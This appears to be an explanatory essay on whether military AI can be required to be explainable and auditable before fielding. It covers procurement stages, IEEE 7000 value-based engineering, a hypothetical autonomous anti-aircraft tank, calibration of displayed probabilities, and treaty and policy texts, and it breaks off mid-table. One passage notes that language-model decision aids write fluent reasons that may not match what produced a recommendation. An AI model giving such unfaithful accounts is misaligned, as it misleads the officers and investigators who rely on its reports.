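# Value-based engineering and transparency in military AI: can explainability and auditability be required before fielding?

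## What fielding, explainability and auditability mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, guide weapons, sort intelligence and help staffs plan operations. Much of this software comes from machine learning, in which engineers tune a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. Such a program can be accurate even when no one, including its engineers, can explain why it gave a particular answer. Governments have responded with statements of principle. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, compared nine of these statements, issued between 2019 and 2025 by France, the United States, NATO, Japan and others, and found that all but one mention traceability, explainability or understanding.

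Fielding a system means releasing it to military units for operational use after development and testing. Any refusal to use a system because it lacks explainability or auditability has to come before then, and refusing is harder than endorsing those properties.

### The path to fielding

Suppose an army wants a small reconnaissance drone whose software marks vehicles in the video. The purchase starts with a stated need, and stopping it costs the least at this stage. Goussac and Boulanin want officials to ask then whether a system without AI could do the same job.

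The army next writes the specification, turning the need into requirements that are explicit, testable and fit to put in a contract. Value-based engineering is a method used at this stage to derive such requirements from the values of the people a system affects. If nobody asks for a stored record of each detection, for example, the supplier may build a drone with no room to keep one, and the army will struggle to add it later.

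The army then invites bids, picks a supplier and signs a contract. The contract specifies what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. It is also the army's best chance to obtain documents and access that the supplier might otherwise withhold as trade secrets.

Test and evaluation, the trials that establish how a system performs and where it fails, can block acceptance if someone has set a pass mark. The procedures developed around aircraft and missiles, which behave the same way each time under the same conditions. Goussac and Boulanin point out that testers of machine-learned software rely on simulations and field trials that give only a partial picture, and that engineers may not be able to locate the fault when a trial goes wrong.

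Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a separate legal review. Member states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The treaty defines none of those terms, so a retrained version of an existing detector may or may not count as "new", and planning software may not count as a means of warfare.

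Final approval varies by country. In the United States, the rules for weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapon systems before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. Formal development begins after the prototypes and experiments, at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Deputy Secretary may waive either or both reviews "in cases of urgent military ...".

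In practice, these phases overlap and repeat in software projects. Britain's current procurement model calls for delivering a minimum usable version quickly and improving it in service, so a condition on fielding has to specify whether it applies again at each update. Ukraine has shortened the process much further by letting units order directly from an online catalogue of more than a thousand products, which reportedly pass a legal and ethical review before they go on sale.

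In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, gives one reason for putting so much weight on the stages before use. Commanders are entitled to assume that the systems their state issues to them are lawful, within any limits the review has set. Nobody expects them to catch an unlawful system that the earlier checks missed.

### Five properties and one truck

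While the drone is in the air, its software draws a box around a truck on a farm track and labels it a military vehicle. Policy texts tend to conflate five different things that people might want to know about that box.

Interpretability is how well people can understand a model's internal workings. With an interpretable detector, a designer could point to the part of the model that reacts to canvas-covered load beds and show how that part raised the score.

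Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a correct and usable account of why the system produced a particular output. For example, the account might be that the label came from the shape of the vehicle's load bed, not the army tents nearby. The account must be faithful, meaning that it reports the real cause rather than a merely plausible one, and it must be short enough to read in the time available. Someone with ten seconds can't use an account that takes forty minutes to read.

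Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the data, model version, design choices and people behind it. Auditability is the ability of an independent reviewer to check, from records and access to the system, what happened and whether the system met its requirements. A system would be traceable but not auditable if the programme office kept complete records but let no one else see them.

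Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what the system will do under given conditions. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, treats predictability and understandability as separate demands: AI should do what people expect, and should do it for intelligible reasons. He has also pointed out that the operators of a drone mapping a network of tunnels cannot foresee its exact movements, however reliable it is, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood replies in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and even of a computer program that follows fixed rules. What matters to Wood is whether people can predict the response to a given input, which is also the kind of predictability a tester can measure.

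Different people need different things from the flagged truck:

| Who | What they want to know | Property that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Did the training photographs teach the model to react to the wrong features? | Interpretability, explainability |
| Tester | How often does it mislabel civilian trucks, and does dusk or rain make it worse? | Predictability |
| Operator | Is this box worth acting on now? | Predictability, and explainability if the account is short enough |
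| Commander | In what terrain and weather can the unit rely on it? | Predictability |
| Investigator | Which model version ran, on which image, and who acted on the label? | Traceability, auditability |
| Public | Has anyone independent of the programme checked it? | Auditability, if the reviewer can publish a finding |

A good score on one row can hide a failure on another. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley imagines an operator who hears that her machine is 90% accurate. The machine may fail whenever visibility is poor and succeed otherwise. If so, poor visibility made up a tenth of the trials, and a unit that flies half its missions in fog should expect failure on half of them. The commander could not predict this from the 90% figure alone, even though it is accurate.

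Obenauer Motley's other example is worse, because the problem would not show up in any accuracy figure. A vision system confuses two buildings and marks the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building also contains enemy fighters, so the mission succeeds and nobody notices the error. Boothby similarly worries that a system may pass the tests in a weapons review by reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic elsewhere with disastrous results. More varied testing would catch some of these cases, and a faithful explanation might catch others. A complete log alone would show which model version chose the building, but not why.

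Official language blurs these distinctions. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, uses "transparency" as an umbrella term for explainability, interpretability, predictability and more. She separates internal transparency, toward a military's own personnel, from external transparency, toward other states and outside reviewers, and expects militaries to offer mostly the internal kind because secrecy makes outside evaluation difficult. The American principle called "traceable" likewise covers both personnel who understand the technology and auditable documentation. Two governments could endorse that principle in good faith and act on it differently, one by running a training course and the other by opening its logs to an inspector.

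### Guns, image networks and language models

How hard these properties are to supply depends heavily on the kind of software.

Rule-based weapons are the oldest class. A close-in defence gun on a warship tracks incoming objects and identifies threats mainly by their speed and heading. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the kinds of radio signals that radars and jammers emit. Many of these weapons count as autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Wood saw growing acceptance of that definition, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the term still in dispute. Wood notes that most of these weapons contain no AI. An engineer can state the rule, so explaining any single engagement takes almost no effort. But a rule that is easy to understand can still be a bad one, because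 a friendly aircraft on the wrong heading at the wrong speed may satisfy it as well as a missile does.

Image-recognition networks, such as the drone's vehicle detector, work differently. The software turns an image into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for "military vehicle". The multipliers in that arithmetic, called weights, are set during training, when a computer adjusts them using many labelled photographs until the scores are mostly right. Nobody writes down what a truck looks like. An engineer can print out every weight, but no line in that very long list of numbers corresponds to "wheel" or "load bed". People call such a system opaque, or a black box, because even when nothing about it is secret, its workings can't be read as reasons for its scores.

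Decision-support systems built on large language models are the newest class. Decision-support software informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. A language model, which is trained to continue text, can summarise a hundred intelligence reports or draft options for a commander. It is opaque for the same reason as the detector, because its learned weights contain no readable rule, but it is far larger. Its output is free text, so there is no short list of possible answers to test against. The supplier may deliver the model as a service and keep updating it, so the version in use may not be the one that passed testing. If an officer asks for reasons, the model will write fluent ones whether or not they match what produced the recommendation.

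Wood distinguishes two sources of opacity. Some systems are opaque in practice because they have too many interacting parts for a person to follow, though in principle someone could. Others are opaque in principle, as the learned process may have no form that a human could follow as reasoning. The difference matters for any rule because better tools and more staff can help with the first kind but may do nothing for the second. It is also unsettled how much of a problem opacity is. The campaign group Article 36 treats it as a barrier to understanding and therefore to predictability and accountability. Wood is less sure that predictability suffers so much, because extensive testing may give people good grounds to expect certain behaviour from a system they cannot explain.

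A single weapon may contain several AI components from different classes. Boothby asks whether a chain of AI systems, each feeding the next, could produce a result that nobody can explain, even if each system can be explained on its own.

American review requirements do not track how opaque a system is either. The Department of Defense directive does not require senior review for operator-supervised guns that defend ships and bases, which makes some sense given how easy they are to understand. It also excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover the truck detector on a reconnaissance drone. The same detector on an armed drone that chooses and attacks its own targets would need six senior approvals. Language models are the hardest class to explain, yet one that recommends targets to a human officer may need none of these approvals, although other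 procurement rules still apply.

### A principle or a condition

A principle, such as "the detector should be appropriately explainable", guides engineers when they trade one feature against another. A team can follow it to a greater or lesser degree, and no particular result counts as a breach. A condition is a requirement that must be met before a system is fielded. It needs a named property, a test with a pass mark, a stage at which someone applies the test, and an official with the authority to block fielding.

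For the truck detector, a condition on auditability might be that no unit receives the drone until a reviewer outside the programme, using only stored records, has identified the model version and reproduced the output for 98 of 100 sampled detections. The numbers are invented, but a supplier can design a system to meet a condition this specific, and a tester can reject one that doesn't. An equivalent condition for explainability is much harder to write, because someone would first have to say how to check that an explanation is correct. Boothby suggests that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses of AI, if anyone can measure trustworthiness, with the highest reserved for decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. A requirement that can be waived is still a condition, though frequent waivers would in effect reduce it to a principle.

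The question is which of the five properties an armed force can make a condition of fielding, for which class of system, and whether anyone would enforce it. Supporters of a binding rule want explainability and auditability required from the start, because they are hard to add later and commanders will rely on the systems they receive. The strictest version would bar autonomous systems whose outputs nobody can explain. Boothby raises this as a possible implication but does not adopt it. Wood and other sceptics answer that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, and that the people who deploy a system need predictable behaviour and close training with it. An intermediate position is to require good records and independent access to them, but keep explanation as a goal. Those who put speed first object to having such requirements before fielding, and they have had political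 backing in Washington during 2026. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

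## The case for designing transparency in from the start: value-based engineering

A condition has to be written before it can be enforced, and value-based engineering (VBE) is a published method for writing one. Engineers who use it identify what the people affected by a system care about, then turn those concerns into requirements listed in the specification alongside range, weight and battery life.

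The main argument for starting that early is practical. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe a telemedicine company that adopted the method after fixing its business purpose, when its managers were reluctant to change direction. Teams can also apply VBE to an existing product, but this is likely to be expensive because the analysis often leads to a different architecture, as it would for the reconnaissance drone with no room for detection logs.

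### Where the method came from

Sarah Spiekermann, who chairs an institute for information systems and society at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, sketched an early version of VBE in 2016. That year the IEEE, the engineers' association behind many technical standards, set up a VBE working group, with Spiekermann as vice-chair and main author of the first drafts. More than thirty experts took part, including some with a background in philosophy. The IEEE approved the resulting standard, IEEE 7000-2021, in June 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022.

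VBE developed mainly from value sensitive design, which researchers began working on in the 1990s. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) adopt its idea that designers have obligations to "indirect" stakeholders, people who don't use a system but are affected by it. They argue that value sensitive design stops short of engineering because its practitioners have published over 200 case studies but no fixed process by which a company could turn a value into a product feature and show how it did so. Value sensitive design still has supporters in defence. Umbrello, in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, proposes a modified version to keep autonomous weapons under human control.

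The philosophy behind VBE comes from Max Scheler (1874–1928), a German philosopher who held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion, as geometric truths do, and that people become aware of them through feeling. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, privacy remains a value even if a chief executive thinks it is outdated. They also adopt Scheler's three-layer vocabulary. A core value is something people want for its own sake. A value quality is the form it takes in a particular setting, and a value disposition is the product feature that makes the quality possible. When students studied a location-tracking app for elderly customers of a fashion shop, they found that the core value was helpfulness. One of its qualities was quick access to staff, and the disposition could be a big green button to call them.

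Many philosophers reject Scheler's view that values are objective, but none of the practical steps requires settling that question. An engineer who thinks values are only strong preferences can still use the three layers to organize them.

### From a concept to a requirement

The international edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), has five processes. In the first, the team defines the system of interest, the single system under analysis, and writes a concept of operations describing what the system will do, where it will do it, what data it will use, and which outside systems it relies on. The team also lists the stakeholders. The telemedicine company's list had 20 entries, including young doctors who had not yet earned the reputation they needed for a good rating on the platform. Because one careless partner can undo everyone else's work, Spiekermann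 and Winkler recommend that the team check whether it can get access to each partner's component.

The second process is the search for values. Stakeholder representatives, including critics of the project, answer three questions drawn from three traditions in ethics:

- From utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences: what good and bad effects would the system have if people used it on a large scale?
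- From virtue ethics, which is concerned with character: what would long use of the system do to the people it affects?
- From duty ethics, which is concerned with principles one must not break: which of the team's own principles does the system touch that they would want society to keep?

If the system will be used somewhere with a different ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question from that tradition. In three case studies, stakeholders answering such questions each named between 16 and 19 values on average. Management students looking at one telemedicine platform found 54 ways it might harm a value and 63 ways it might promote one.

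The team then groups this material into clusters, each with a core value and its qualities. Stakeholders usually describe a value incompletely, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy. For example, someone may object to a company selling his recordings but not think of his other privacy rights under European law. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters using the standard's seven criteria, which include whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether the leaders could take personal responsibility for the order they have chosen. The ranking comes close to a trade-off between values, since developers later use it to decide what to build first, though Spiekermann and Winkler insist that it is not one.

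In the third process the team writes ethical value requirements, or EVRs, for each pairing of a core value and a quality. An EVR may be technical or organisational, and it should contain something a tester can measure, so "respect privacy" is too vague. Spiekermann and Winkler's example is that users must be able to give consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and understandable to a layperson. The shop's green button also needs an organisational EVR, because it only helps if the shop hires enough staff to answer it.

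The fourth process is risk-based design. For every EVR, the team identifies threats, meaning anything that might stop the system from meeting it, and specifies a control against each one. When the stakes are high, as with health or security, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and records any risk that remains after the controls. The team enters all of this in a Value Register, where a numbered chain links each control to its threat, then to the EVR, and then to the value originally raised.

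Transparency management is the fifth process. Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists ten principles of VBE in *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung* (2023), his slides for a forum on Europe's planned Future Combat Air System. He describes the principle of transparency in terms of two documents. One is a public statement of the values the organisation has committed to, endorsed by its leaders. The other is the register, where managers and auditors can see what the designers were trying to achieve and how strongly they guarded against each threat.

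A new kind of specialist, the Value Lead, guides the team through this. Value Leads need to know moral philosophy and enough engineering to talk to developers. They run the discussions, sort the results and analyse the requirements. Responsibility stays with the whole team and its managers, so the Value Lead is not, in the standard's words, "the person in charge of ethics". Value Leads must also keep their own opinions out of the results and stop the team from starting with a ready-made list of principles.

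### The Smart Gepard

*How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) applies the method to a weapon. *Innere Führung* is the leadership philosophy of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, under which soldiers remain citizens with a conscience and must refuse criminal orders. Yvonne Hofstetter has a stake in the method's success. She founded and co-directs 21strategies, a defence AI company, and served as Value Lead for GhostPlay, a military AI project with funding from a Bundeswehr research centre. The observatory that published the study is part of GhostPlay.

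Hofstetter and Verbovszky imagine a "Smart Gepard", a decommissioned anti-aircraft tank in which AI replaces the crew of three. The engineering team must first define the system of interest. It could be the AI software alone, but if the software relies on the tank's sensors, the analysis must include those too, and if the software takes its data from a network, the analysis must include the suppliers of that data. The stakeholders also depend on where the system is used. A demonstrator on a test range would mainly interest auditors, procurement agencies, researchers and the German parliament. A Smart Gepard fighting in Ukraine would affect soldiers, civilians and opposing governments, so the team would have to consider their values as well.

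For this reason, an IEEE 7000 certificate covers one system, not the company that makes it. That suits a fielding decision, which is also about one system. It also means that a certificate for the demonstrator should count for little when the same tank is used in combat.

The three ethical questions raise different issues about the tank. A utilitarian would notice that an uncrewed vehicle puts no crew at risk. Duty ethics starts from the rule against killing, to which the law makes an exception for enemy soldiers in combat. Under virtue ethics, the stakeholders would ask whether firing from a safe distance might make operators careless or make killing seem trivial.

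Suppose one stakeholder insists that the AI must never act on its calculations without permission. The Value Lead files this under the core value of human dignity, with "human authorization of fire" as the quality through which the tank would respect it. That is still too vague to build. Hofstetter and Verbovszky suggest three things that the operator's screen could provide:

- the probability that the target is a legitimate adversary, such as 98.9%;
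- a countdown of the seconds during which firing would still be useful;
- a button with which the operator hands the engagement over to the AI.

Each of these gives a tester something to check. For the countdown, the authors want assurance that the software handles uncertainty in the raw data and calculates correctly on new data. They also suggest publishing the test data with the system. In their view, an error in the probability threatens human dignity itself, so the team must not rank it alongside ordinary software risks and must assess the technology more fully.

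The authorisation button protects dignity only if the operator has time to refuse, but the countdown on the screen encourages a quick yes. An additional EVR could set a minimum decision time, or require the weapon to hold fire if the countdown ends without an answer. The method allows for such a requirement, but someone in the discussion has to think of it.

### What 98.9% would have to mean

The probability is the easiest item on the screen to misread, though it looks like the most useful. Suppose that 1 in every 100 vehicles that the Smart Gepard's sensors pick up, on the ground or in the air, is hostile. Suppose also that the detector is good, with a sensitivity of 99% (it flags 99 of every 100 hostile vehicles) and a false-positive rate of 1% (it wrongly flags 1 of every 100 others).

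Out of 100,000 vehicles, 1,000 are hostile, and the detector flags 990 of them. The other 99,000 are not hostile, and it flags 1% of those, which is also 990. So only half of the flagged vehicles are hostile. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(hostile, given a flag) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

The detector has not malfunctioned. Hostile vehicles are so rare that a small error rate among all the others produces as many flags as a high success rate among the hostile ones. The share of hostile vehicles, known as the base rate, makes an enormous difference:

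| Share of vehicles that are hostile | Hostile vehicles flagged, per 100,000 seen | Other vehicles flagged | Chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The top row is the one most likely to mislead a tester. If the army runs its trial with equal numbers of hostile and other vehicles, 99 of every 100 flags will be correct, and a display reading 98.9% will seem accurate. But where only 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, half the flags with that same reading will be wrong. Testing on new data would not expose the problem if the new data had the same half-and-half mix. Publishing the test data might, because an outsider could count the hostile and other vehicles.

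An EVR for this display therefore has to require calibration, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right, and specify the mix of vehicles for which this must hold. With invented thresholds, it might read: "Of the targets that the display rates at 95% or higher, at least 95 in 100 are hostile in trials where the share of hostile vehicles matches the area of operation. The display shows the assumed share, and if nobody can estimate the share, it shows no percentage." Part of this requirement is organisational, because engineers cannot know the share of hostile vehicles in next month's battle. An intelligence officer would have to estimate it and keep the estimate current while the enemy tries to change the share.

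Such a requirement can also show that the hardware is not good enough. For a flag to have a 98.9% chance of being right where 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000. To show that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 27,000 non-hostile vehicles past the detector without a single false alarm. Adding a second, equally good sensor could also raise the chance from 50% to 99%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Another frame from the same camera would often repeat the error.

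The word "legitimate" raises a further difficulty. A detector can estimate what kind of vehicle it has detected, but whether the people inside are lawful targets also depends on facts such as whether they are surrendering. Even a perfectly calibrated probability that something is an enemy vehicle would therefore overstate the probability that firing on it is lawful. The EVR should specify which of these probabilities the operator sees.

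### Where explainability comes in

The three items on the Smart Gepard's screen include how confident the AI is and how long the operator has, but none explains what made the AI pick this target. Hofstetter and Verbovszky would probably not see this as an oversight. They class transparency with robustness as an ordinary quality attribute that any competent software specification should cover, and as "far from sufficient" for realising values such as dignity or justice. IEEE's official description of the standard (2021) gives transparency a higher place, naming it first among the ethical values that the standard should help organisations consider. But considering a value is much less than requiring it, and IEEE also warns that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy.

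The transparency process does not fill the gap either, judging by Koch's account of what VBE organisations disclose. The policy statement and the register describe what the designers valued, what they feared and what they did about it. A company could publish both in full for a neural network whose outputs nobody can explain. A related standard, IEEE 7001, covers the transparency of autonomous systems themselves.

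Because of the rule against ready-made lists, a team could well follow VBE faithfully and end up with no requirement for explainability. Spiekermann and Winkler defend the rule with the fashion shop example. Students who had read a list of common principles before analysing the tracking app named privacy as the main ethical issue, while students who had instead visited the shop and talked to elderly customers named helpfulness. The second group did learn something the first had missed. But people on the spot may not mention explainability, because its absence does no harm until something goes wrong. Spiekermann and Winkler admit a similar problem with privacy, which many users do not feel a need for.

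The demand to know why the tank fired can also enter the process in other ways. An accident investigator among the stakeholders might raise it, or the Value Lead might find it in the legal literature while filling out the dignity cluster. The team would then write an EVR for it, but VBE doesn't supply a test of faithfulness, only a place to specify one.

Auditability fares better, because the numbered chain in the register lets an outsider trace a displayed countdown back to the person who wanted it and forward to the control that protects it. VBE's insistence on access to partners' systems could matter even more. According to Koch, organisations that follow VBE avoid outside services that they can neither control nor inspect. An army that took this seriously would hesitate to use a language model that a supplier runs on its own servers and updates when it likes. However, the register documents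 only the design, so an investigator could learn from it why the screen has a countdown, but not what the countdown showed on the night of an attack.

Koch's slides show the awkward position of people who want to certify such systems. He lists explainability among the marks of mature AI and calls it the basis for approval, but later writes that understanding how AI works "quickly becomes impossible" and that certification processes apply mainly to development as a whole. VBE fits the later view well because it offers an authority evidence of careful development.

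### What the evidence amounts to

Hofstetter and Verbovszky based their account of the Bundeswehr's values on interviews with ten officers in 2022, a sample they acknowledge was not representative. The guiding question was also leading, because it invited the officers to help create a "morally good Smart Comrade" that the Bundeswehr would willingly use and that would establish technology leadership. All ten supported the use of AI, which is unsurprising given that question. They also agreed that only the military leader who uses it bears the responsibility.

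The officers set conditions for accepting that responsibility. One asked for "really good training, and very realistic training". Another expected standards specifying how often, and with what probability of error, the AI must reach a given result in a given scenario. A third thought leaders should decide for themselves whether to use the AI, without an order from above. The authors write that soldiers want to know their AI "inside and out", but the officers they quote ask for practice and error rates, meaning predictability. In the quoted remarks, none of them asks for the system to explain its individual outputs.

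Other remarks suggest why an officer might come to want that. One was that a soldier can stand by a mistake as long as he can give his reasons for acting. Another was that an AI decision that led to fewer deaths might still be worse in the end, because the relatives of the dead would have nobody to talk to about it. An officer who pressed the button because the screen showed 98.9% could tell those relatives only why he trusted the machine, not why it chose the target.

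Outside defence, most of the evidence for VBE comes from the people who designed it, including Spiekermann and Winkler, who both sat on the working group. They report that VBE uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. They also report that the technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, thought it would change 80–85% of how one designs a system and would use it again. These results suggest that people find more potential harms when they look for them in a structured way, but they do not show how many of those harms the finished product avoided.

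In *AI Watch*, an independent assessment by the European Commission's research service, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) examined how far eight IEEE documents could support the EU's AI Act. The Act was then still a proposal, and it now exempts purely military systems. Two experts reviewed each document separately before agreeing on a verdict. They credited IEEE 7000 with being mature and having traceable requirements, and thought an assessor could verify compliance fairly easily because the standard specifies the necessary evidence in detail.

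Their reservations matter more for weapons. The standard mainly covers the early stages, so it would need additions for deployment and monitoring, and it does not discuss the opacity of machine-learning systems in detail. It works best when designers know where and how people will use the system, as they do for a tank's fire control but much less for a general-purpose language model. Because the standard lets its adopters choose the values, a team can comply fully while building in values that don't address the risks a regulator cares about.

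European work on combat aircraft has also taken up VBE. IEEE AESS's *AI for Aerospace and Electronic Systems*, a lecture abstract, outlines the method with the example of future air combat systems and describes the engineers' task as designing automation that people can master mentally and emotionally. Both the abstract and Koch's slides describe an ambition, and neither reports how a system built this way performed. The Smart Gepard has not been built. For now, the case for VBE in defence therefore rests on the reasoning behind it and on civilian trials.

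### Whose values, and who ranks them

The ten interviewees were all officers of one army, yet their associations with *Innere Führung* ranged, in the authors' words, from adventurousness to Zeitgeist. One general remarked that others would say "Ethical is when we win and they lose". None of the ten could speak for the people the weapon would be used against. VBE addresses this in principle by requiring the team to include indirect stakeholders, and campaign groups can stand in for people who cannot attend. A defence ministry could also consult the public through participatory value evaluation, a survey method in which respondents choose between options under a limited budget or another constraint, as a decision-maker would. The results would at least show what citizens give up when they ask for more human control. Civilians in the country where the weapon would be used would still be hard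 to reach, and secrecy would keep many critics out of the design of a real weapon.

Manufacturers' influence on the ranking is a more serious worry. Hofstetter and Verbovszky write that the priorities must take account of the maker's mission and vision, and that its justified economic interests "should and must be included". This is realistic for a shopping app, but for a weapon it allows a firm that profits from sales to help decide how much human authorisation matters compared with speed. Koch's ten principles contain two safeguards: an organisation may not rank its own values above the law, and it should seriously consider abandoning a project on ethical grounds. The second would be hard for a company competing for a contract to follow. A better safeguard may be to let the buyer do the ranking. An army writes its own specification, so it could run the first three processes itself and give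 suppliers a finished set of EVRs.

Some members of the standards body doubted that value-based engineering belonged in defence at all, and the vote on whether it could apply to military systems was very close. One of its aims had been to restrain digital businesses that neglected law and ethics in order to grow. Hofstetter and Verbovszky reply that the state has a stronger duty than any company to build lawful technology, because the constitution binds it directly. That is a good argument for giving armed forces some such method, but it does not show that a process designed with consumer technology in mind will work against an enemy who is trying to deceive the system.

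IEEE 7000 is also voluntary. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a comparison of ethical frameworks, contrasts it with binding law and concludes that voluntary standards may be limited in addressing large-scale risks because they can't be enforced. A NATO website lists IEEE 7000-2021, and Hofstetter and Verbovszky reported in 2023 that the alliance was considering reusing or amending it, but the listing does not require members to apply it. A buyer can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

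Even then, the contract would bind the supplier only to a process, which might not produce explainability. But VBE teams must keep their choices within the law, so a legal duty to make targeting software explainable would enter the analysis even if no stakeholder had raised it, and no manufacturer could set it aside by ranking other values higher.

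## The case for a binding rule, and what current military rules demand

A binding rule that military AI must be explainable and auditable before fielding could come from a treaty, a statute or a defence ministry's own orders. Supporters base their case mainly on obligations that commanders already have.

### Why supporters want a hard condition

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also requires weapons reviews, whoever plans or orders an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A court would judge the commander on what she knew or should have known at the time, not on how the attack turned out.

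A commander might send an armed drone that chooses and attacks its own targets over a valley after hearing that its truck detector was right in 97% of trials. It is market day, and forty canvas-covered farm trucks are parked along the road. Nobody has told her that the detector reacts mainly to canvas-covered load beds, and she can't learn this from the 97% figure. The law requires her to weigh the expected harm to civilians, but she can only guess at it because she doesn't know what the drone will treat as a target. Supporters of a binding rule conclude that no army should put a commander in that position, however well the drone scored.

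Better testing might have helped her. If the army had reported error rates for farm trucks separately, she would have seen the danger without an explanation of the model. Supporters can reply that testers measure only the conditions they think of, and are more likely to think of canvas if they know what the model reacts to.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, published its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. The user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will come, because the weapon fires when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The ICRC therefore wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on using autonomous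 weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use, with a human supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

That comes close to making explainability a condition of legality. However, the ICRC wants the weapon's effects explained, while engineers who work on explainability usually try to explain a model's outputs. Thorough trials alone might allow a commander to explain the drone's likely effects in the valley ("it will strike large vehicles with covered load beds, and there are none on this road at night"). The ICRC's proposed ban also covers only autonomous weapons, not software that recommends the same truck to an officer.

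Another argument for a binding rule is that investigators need to be able to explain an attack afterwards. Suppose the drone destroys a farm truck, and the commander tells the investigator that the system classified it as military. If nobody can find out why, the investigator can't tell whether the commander was reckless, the supplier was negligent, or the fault was unforeseeable. The army should prosecute the commander in the first case, pursue the supplier in the second, and correct the model in the third. Most war crimes also require proof of intent or knowledge, which is hard to establish when nobody, including the accused, knew what the machine was reacting to. Supporters fear that either no one will be held responsible or the blame will fall on the most junior person involved.

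In *Responsible by Design* (2025), the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched, calls for developers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout a system's life. The commission's 18 members included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's 2023 directive. They want the same of the institutions that use the software, since an army may have no procedure for questioning even a well-designed system. In a foreword, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers point out that AI's ability to find patterns becomes a weakness when the training data do not match the situation on the ground, or when an enemy manipulates the system. The farm trucks in the valley are an example of mismatched training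 data.

GC REAIM offers guidance, and the report binds nobody. Its central idea is compatible with a hard condition but does not amount to one.

The cost argument for acting early can be made more exact. Suppose that a recorder for each detection costs one unit per drone if engineers include it in the design and *k* units if they add it later, and that the army will eventually need it with probability *p*. Waiting has an expected cost of *k* × *p*, so specifying the recorder early is cheaper whenever

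*p* > 1/*k*.

If retrofitting a recorder costs ten times as much as installing it at the start, a 10% chance of needing it is enough to justify installing it at the start. For a weapon that may kill civilians, the chance that somebody will demand records is surely higher than 10%. But this argument only works for things a supplier can deliver at a known price. It is a good argument for recorders and access rights but a much weaker one for explanations, because the army may not be able to buy a faithful explanation of a neural network at any price.

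Commercial pressure is another reason to prefer a binding rule to a principle. If a contract sets a minimum range but asks only for "appropriate" transparency, a programme manager choosing between a recorder and two extra kilometres of range will probably choose the range. A policy that puts speed first, like the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, increases that pressure. A binding rule applies to every bidder, so a careful company doesn't lose the contract to one that left the recorder out.

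Some supporters would add that the law already contains such a condition, because reviewers can't honestly complete an Article 36 review if they can't establish how the weapon will behave. This is a reasonable reading, but the treaty lets each state choose its own evidence. The United States never ratified the Protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy.

### What five texts require

Governments have mostly written their demands for transparency into documents weaker than a treaty. Five of them matter most here.

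The two American texts are Directive 3000.09 and the "traceable" principle, one of five ethical AI principles that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains a principle of "explainability and traceability". The British text is *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive of the Ministry of Defence. The fifth is the Blueprint for Action, which about sixty states endorsed at the September 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

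| Text | Operative words | Whom it binds | Evidence required | Does failure stop fielding? | Who can waive it |
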